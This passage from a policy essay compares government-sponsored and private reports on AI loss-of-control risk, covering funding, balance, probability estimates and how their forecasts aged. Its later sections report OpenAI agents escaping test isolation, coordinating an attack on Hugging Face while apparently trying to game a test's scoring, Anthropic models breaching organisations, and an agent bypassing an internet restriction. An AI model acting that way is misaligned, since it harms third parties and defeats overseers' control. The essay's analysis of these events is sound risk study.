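Governments can also withhold their support from the finished text. The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 report but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed at its release. The country had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, shortly before publication, so the refusal may have been part of a general retreat from international bodies. The Commerce Department, which had an official on the advisory panel, did not explain the decision.

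The American refusal did not visibly change the report. No sentence needed American consent, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft. If delegates had been approving the summary line by line, the American delegation could have held out for changes to any point it disliked, forcing the writers to choose between a weaker text and no agreed text.

The refusal would be evidence that the report is one-sided if American officials had sent strong counter-arguments and the writers had dismissed them, but not if the officials' comments were minor and the White House made the decision for unrelated reasons. Both explanations fit the public record. Publishing the American comments, or at least the writers' replies to them, would help show which is correct.

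The United States voted against the appointments to the UN Panel in February but still sent officials to Geneva in July, when the members presented their report. Brookings reports that Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke there about AI adoption and economic growth. It would probably be useful to have a government with that outlook criticize an alarming draft, but risky to give that government a veto.

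### Independence against ownership

The main argument for government approval is that governments find it harder to disown a report they helped write. The Carnegie and Oxford group led by Pouget and Dennis thought this argument strong enough to recommend an IPCC-like process for the UN, though they accepted that it would be slow and less scientifically independent. They thought reaching agreement was politically valuable in itself, because the officials who argue over the report's wording go on to negotiate treaties and write national rules.

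To make up for this, they wanted a separate annual report on advanced AI, with international academics controlling the text and governments perhaps only endorsing the questions. They thought these academics could cover forecasts and scenarios, which governments are likely to politicise. But academics with this freedom can still miss an argument.

Pouget and colleagues also warned against a purely scientist-led process inside the UN. They thought it might dilute the content on AI risks and would still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every state. The Panel that the General Assembly created is close to this model, but its members finished a report in under four months, faster than 193 governments could have approved one line by line.

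Other UN-linked bodies offer compromises. The UN committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, lets governments supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but not approve them. The General Assembly then acknowledges the findings in resolutions. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this model would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and only 31 countries sit on the committee. At the biodiversity body IPBES, governments help set the scope and approve the summary, usually with less line-by-line scrutiny than at the IPCC.

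While diplomats were still negotiating the Panel's terms, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed letting a council of 40 states revise the text and approve it by a two-thirds majority, with dissents noted. It would take 14 states to block a sentence, whereas one determined delegation can delay it at the IPCC. A state objecting alone would lose the vote, but its reasons would be on record. However, a large bloc could impose its own wording, so the report's authors would need some right to refuse.

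Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. He thinks institutions that fail to balance these needs lose their authority.

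The two AI bodies do not recommend policies. Mila reports that Bengio and Ressa presented this as a way to keep the Panel's work from becoming politicised. It may stop governments from feeling attacked, but it gives them no reason to see the findings as their own.

A report can have influence without government approval. Pouget and colleagues point to the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which Britain commissioned and published in 2006. The UN drew on it although UN member governments had approved none of it. Scott Singer and Kwan Yee Ng, who co-wrote the proposal with Pouget, later wrote for the 2026 report, so the proposal is not quite an outsider's view, but its example is fair.

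Government approval and balance are both valuable, but a report can have one without the other. Delegates represent their governments' interests, which will sometimes lead them to defend a neglected argument, but they have no particular reason to look for one. Open registration of reviewers and published replies to their comments would do more to bring missing arguments into the text, and neither requires government approval. A sceptic could submit an argument in writing, and the report's writers would have to accept it or explain publicly why they had not.

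If review comments are published, a company may be less candid about an unreleased model because its rivals will read them, and an official may avoid saying anything that could embarrass a minister. The organisers could remove names and hold back confidential details. Replying to the comments would also add work for a small team that already has to produce a report every year. Bengio's writers could start by publishing only the ten most serious objections they rejected, with their reasons.

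## Comparing public, philanthropic and industry reports on loss of control

If public funding makes reports more balanced, comparing government-sponsored reports with other work on the same risk should show a difference. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Nor does anyone seem to have studied the International AI Safety Report's citations, authors or balance, although its reference list is publicly available.

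The closest work is *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which contains a plan to sample at least 30 papers on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and have two people check each one for five signs of good scientific practice. In a pilot, the coders found no independent verification in any paper they checked. Even a careful synthesis of such results would leave them unverified. The plan covers original research, so it would not show whether Bengio's writers had summarised that research fairly.

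Until someone does a proper study, a reader can ask the same questions about a few well-known documents. These are the two government-sponsored reports already discussed and four others, from philanthropy, universities and industry, that deal with loss of control or a closely related topic.

### Four documents from outside government

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher on the staff of Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report for his employer on whether AI systems that seek power could end human control of the future. He broke the danger into six claims about the period to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

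1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Building safe ones will be much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people in ways that do great damage (65%).
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%).
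6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives just over 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Open Philanthropy also asked outsiders to review the report, and he published their reviews with his replies. The reviewers' estimates ranged from far below 0.001% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 75% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

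*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story told month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit funded by donations. In the story, an American company automates its own research during 2027 and ends up with a system it cannot trust. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other, people slow down in time and keep control. The supporting pages include forecasts of when certain capabilities will arrive but no estimate of how likely either ending is. Kokotajlo and his colleagues promised prize money for the best rival scenarios.

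Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. They argue that change will be slow, since electricity took decades to change factories, and that ordinary safeguards can work, since engineers already control other systems with audits, limits on access and automatic cut-offs. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether it is above zero. Columbia University and a charity that supports journalism jointly created the publisher, the Knight First Amendment Institute, so the sceptics' best-known essay also benefited from philanthropy.

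In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also from April 2025, Rohin Shah and about 30 colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define, roughly, as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. They find it plausible that someone will build AGI by 2030. They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers should train the model well, using other AI systems to help people judge its work, and should then monitor and restrict it as if it were an employee who might be a spy. They say little about whether a company should build AGI at all.

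### The same questions for all six

| Document | Who paid | Is a probability of loss of control stated? | Are the strongest opposing arguments given? | Are they answered? | Did people who disagree write it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Britain and Mila supply the secretariat; many funders support the writers' employers | No | Two sceptical reasons in one sentence | No | Sceptics were on the team |
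| United Nations Panel, 2026 | Germany, Japan, Spain, Omidyar Network Fund | No | No | No | Unclear; one general disclaimer |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Yes: 5%, later over 10% | Yes, claim by claim | Yes | No, but he published critics' reviews |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Private donations | No, only dates | Partly, in supporting pages | Partly | No |
| *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 | Princeton and the Knight Institute | No | Several of them | Yes | No |
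| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Google | No | Mainly objections to its assumptions | Partly | No |

The two public reports drew on the widest range of contributors, whereas each of the other four documents comes from one person or a group of close colleagues. But the public reports handle the arguments worst, and readers will find objections stated at length and then answered only in the private documents.

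Part of the reason is that Carlsmith, like Narayanan and Kapoor, has to persuade readers who may disagree, and so looks for the objections those readers will raise. A synthesis report has to satisfy a hundred contributors instead, and listing two views offends fewer of them than saying why one is weaker. A privately funded synthesis would probably have the same problem.

Carlsmith's report does best on most of the questions, although the largest funder of work on AI risk paid for it. He gave a numerical estimate, broke it into steps so that critics could see which one they rejected, and let them respond in public. His estimate could still be wrong. He chose which objections to discuss, his employer chose the reviewers, and his percentages are of little use to someone who rejects his way of dividing the problem. But a sceptic could make more use of his report than of anything in the two public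 reports.

The sponsors' interests are easier to see in the remedies than in the descriptions of the risk. Bengio and colleagues list AI systems without goals as a promising line of research, which is the approach of the chair's own laboratory, LawZero. Shah and his colleagues recommend methods that Google DeepMind's researchers work on. The United Nations report calls a UN-based platform for talks between companies, governments and scientists "one promising option". These may all be good ideas, and people naturally work on what they think will help, but the sponsor's influence in the drug reviews also showed in the recommendations.

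### Why only one gives a number

Three of the four private documents, like the government reports, don't state a probability, so the omission doesn't show that governments are too timid to give one. Carlsmith probably gave one because a grant-maker has to compare the danger from AI with other uses of its money.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives a technical explanation for why most analysis of catastrophic AI risk consists of scenarios, with few methods for saying how probable each one is or which matters more. It describes how American regulators in 1975 estimated the chance of a severe accident at a nuclear reactor. Engineers listed the ways that pumps, valves and operators could fail, put a probability on each, and combined them. This works when people can list the failures in advance. No such list exists for AI systems, because they operate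 in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the failure.

Carlsmith's six steps are a rough version of the reactor method, and they have the weakness that Jackson and colleagues describe, because his inputs are judgements rather than failure rates. If someone thinks safe systems will be harder to get than he does, and raises the third figure from 40% to 80%, the final estimate doubles to about 10%. The record of past accidents could not show which figure is better.

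Malcolm Murray co-wrote that paper and was a chapter lead on the 2026 report, so Bengio's team knew about these difficulties firsthand. It would have helped if the team had said, where officials would look for the number, that the method was missing.

### An experiment with sceptics and worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* gives the best available evidence on whether balance needs a public sponsor. Open Philanthropy funded the study, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, and the Forecasting Research Institute released it in 2024. It describes an eight-week "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed agreed to work on the same question together.

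The researchers recruited 11 people who thought the danger from AI was small and 11 who thought it was large. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two were experts in a relevant field. The worried group were all experts suggested by Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, and many of its members worry about AI. Everyone read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls.

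The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population under one million or its yearly output under $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
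| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Neither group changed its estimate much. In terms of odds, the worried group's estimate fell by a quarter and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. In the earlier example, each good argument multiplied the odds by 1.5, so eight weeks of discussion changed either group's estimate by less than one such argument would. A sceptic would need about 13 of them, all pointing the same way, to reach the worried group's final estimate. Even the small changes had little to do with the discussion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention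 after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and his co-writers found moderate evidence that the two sides had not simply failed to understand each other, since each group could summarise the other's case well. Both groups agreed that very powerful AI was coming. They differed over how soon it would far exceed people at everything that matters, how often such systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

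These differences arose from how the two groups treated arguments. The worried group was more willing to rely on multi-step arguments, and pointed out that the arrival of a cleverer species, such as our own, had often been fatal for others. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour before they believed in it.

The researchers looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, which would leave about 95% of the disagreement.

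This finding makes it seem less likely that commissioning the missing rebuttals would change many minds. But the researchers chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, and officials have less settled views, so the rebuttals could still be useful. The finding also suggests that a report should explain what kind of evidence each side accepts, since that divides them more than any one argument does.

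The result also gives some support to Trammell's guess that many people would reject the full case for AI risk if they had to hear it. He suggests that most people who reject the case leave before they hear all of it. Here the sceptics stayed, put in more than twice as many hours as the worried group, and were still unconvinced. A fairer test would start with people who had no opinion.

The study was more balanced in procedure than either government report. It had equal numbers on each side, it published every median, and its result did not help the funder's side. The recruiting had two faults, though a government could have made the same mistakes. Open Philanthropy's staff helped choose the worried group, and the sceptics were mostly generalists, so someone like LeCun or Mitchell might have made a stronger technical case against the danger.

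Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Rosenberg and colleagues' paper, was later a writer on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Its writing team therefore included someone who knew how to identify and quantify a disagreement, but the report gave no figures on loss of control.

Opponents have also written together without government help. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and three of his colleagues joined Narayanan and Kapoor in a short essay on their common ground for *Asterisk*, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. They agreed that AI should be thought of as a normal technology until much stronger systems arrive, that such systems would not be normal if they came soon, that nobody has solved alignment, and that AI should not control critical systems. An official could act on several of these points. All six people signed the essay, whereas readers of a report with over 100 contributors can't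 be sure that all of them agree with any particular sentence.

### How the 2026 report has aged

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the sustained autonomous operation required for loss of control was "not yet feasible". Agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and could not adapt to unexpected obstacles, but the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

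The seven-month doubling time came from METR, which measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half of the time. That figure was sound as an average since 2019. In January 2026, a few days before the launch, METR published updated measurements, "Time Horizon 1.1", in which the average over the whole period was still about six and a half months but the doubling time since 2024 was only 89 days. The writers had stopped collecting evidence by then, but they could still have warned readers that the trend might have sped up, because METR had already said so in March 2025.

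The choice of average makes a large difference to anyone planning a year ahead. If the length of the tasks that agents can handle doubles every seven months, it grows to about three times its current level in a year. If it doubles every 89 days, it grows to about 17 times. The United Nations report of July uses a doubling every 4.6 months since October 2024, which gives a factor of six.

Later measurements fit the faster trend better. METR's January table gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. Four months after that release, the seven-month trend would have put the best model at about eight hours and the 89-day trend at about 14. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March, at no less than 16 hours. The exact pace is uncertain, because METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons beyond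 16 hours and a March correction lowered recent results by up to a fifth, but the seven-month figure was too slow on any reading.

This does not by itself refute "not yet feasible". METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with a clear measure of success, and a model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. In the same report, Bengio's team used a stricter standard, saying that agents could *reliably* complete only some tasks of about half an hour. Someone who needed an agent to run unsupervised for weeks in a messy setting could have defended the sentence in May.

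It was harder to defend by August, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. According to METR's investigation, published in August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted about three days. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

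Bengio's team had also written that when current models show such behaviour, "they typically fail in basic ways or are detected". OpenAI's agents did not fail in basic ways. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The word "typically" leaves room for exceptions, but an official who had relied on that sentence in the spring would have been unprepared for the attack.

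### Whether it was loss of control

The July incident met the first half of the 2026 report's definition because the agents were outside anyone's control for several days. Nobody at OpenAI was directing the attack, and nobody there knew for certain who had carried it out until about a week after it ended.

The incident did not meet the second half of the definition, that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Once OpenAI knew, it moved to contain the agents. In August it also announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, which is expensive for a company in a race but not extremely so. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them, which is closer to cheating in an exam than to a bid for power. By the report's definition, then, the incident was a near miss rather than loss of control. The agents had some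 of the capabilities and some of the propensity, and their environment gave them an opening.

Someone using a looser definition could disagree. In its preliminary report, the UN Panel describes a growing risk of "losing control of one or more AI agents" but does not say how costly it must be to regain control before the term applies. In that sense, the agents were out of control in July, and a newspaper used those words in the headline of an article about the Panel's September brief. Although Bengio helps lead both bodies, they could describe the same event differently.

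No one can apply the stricter definition until after an incident. On 14 July, nobody could have known how difficult it would be to regain control. A report that counts only the worst outcome may also record years of near misses as uneventful. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason, and a later edition could do the same without changing its definition.

### How the other forecasts have fared

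The 2026 report erred by underestimating what AI could do. This is evidence against the criticism that the project exaggerates the danger, since a writer biased towards alarm would be expected to overstate AI's abilities. The evidence is weak, however, because someone can underestimate how capable agents are and still overestimate the chance that they will escape permanently.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues erred in the other direction. Early in 2026 they compared their scenario with what had happened in 2025 and found that the progress they could measure had run at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace. Their new model, published at the end of December, put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier one had. Then METR's numbers kept rising. In "Q1 2026 Timelines Update", from April, Kokotajlo and two colleagues put the doubling time at between four and four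 and a half months, a faster trend that brings the dates forward again. They deserve credit for checking their forecasts in public, but their headline date moved by years within a few months.

The scenario may have placed dangerous behaviour too late. No model in it is judged capable of breaking into servers, copying itself and hiding until January 2027. The agents of July 2026 broke into servers six months earlier, although there is no sign that they could have survived for long on their own.

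Narayanan and Kapoor expect change over decades, so their main forecast cannot be tested yet. The early evidence on jobs that the UN Panel reviews is mixed. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages, which fits their forecast, but among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment has fallen by about 15% relative to others. They also made a more precise prediction, that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In one experiment cited in the UN report, a model tuned for persuasion shifted opposition voters' attitudes by up to 25 percentage points. This is a large effect, but changing what people say about a candidate in a laboratory is not the same as getting them to act against their own interests.

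Both sides can cite the July incident as evidence. Isolation is the sort of ordinary safeguard that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, and it failed. The remedies were also ordinary (better isolation, closer monitoring and a pause), and they seem to have contained the damage. A run of such incidents in which the usual repairs stopped working would count against the essay. By late September OpenAI had reported another agent getting around a restriction, this one on internet access, so it is still unclear whether those repairs will keep working.

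Shah and his colleagues at Google DeepMind made almost no claims that events could have refuted by now. They said only that very capable AI was plausible by 2030, and assumed that progress would come without sudden leaps. Their advice to treat a model as if it might be working against its developers, however well they have trained it, looks better after July than before. Carlsmith's forecast runs to 2070, but the events of 2026 make his first two claims look more likely than he thought in 2021. Those were never the claims that mattered most, because the sceptics in the forecasting study already gave very powerful AI a 90% probability.

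Vague forecasts have an unfair advantage in this comparison. No outcome could disprove the 2026 report's statement that progress to 2030 might slow, continue or speed up. The "not yet feasible" statement was more useful because it could be proved wrong. An organisation that wanted to protect its reputation would learn to make fewer statements that could be proved wrong, and governments have at least as much reputation to protect as charities do.

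### What six documents cannot show

Six hand-picked documents cannot show that sponsorship caused any difference between them. They were chosen because they are well known, so the selection probably misses careful but dull reports on loss of control from every kind of sponsor. The documents differ in length, date, purpose and subject as well as funding. Carlsmith's estimate includes futures in which people permanently lose power but survive, whereas the forecasters' estimates cover only extinction or near-total collapse, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

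Six documents are too few to establish a pattern in any case. If exactly two of them had some fault, and faults fell at random, those two would be the public ones about 7% of the time, because there are 15 ways to choose two documents from six. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they take a pattern seriously, so even a perfect match between sponsor and fault would not meet that threshold.

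The six documents are also not independent of each other. Narayanan and Kapoor both worked on Bengio's report, and its informal reviewers included Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the Google DeepMind paper, and one of the five people who wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021. If these people influenced one another, the documents will be more alike than their sponsors are, and comparing them will understate any effect of the funding.

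Barnes and Bero needed 106 reviews to separate the effect of tobacco money from other factors. A similar study of AI would collect every substantial report on loss of control from, say, 2021 to 2026, remove the names, and ask assessors from both sides of the debate to score how each report treats the opposing case. There may not be 106 such reports. An experiment would need fewer. It could randomly assign willing experts to two panels and have each write ten pages on loss of control from the same literature, one for a government and the other for a foundation.
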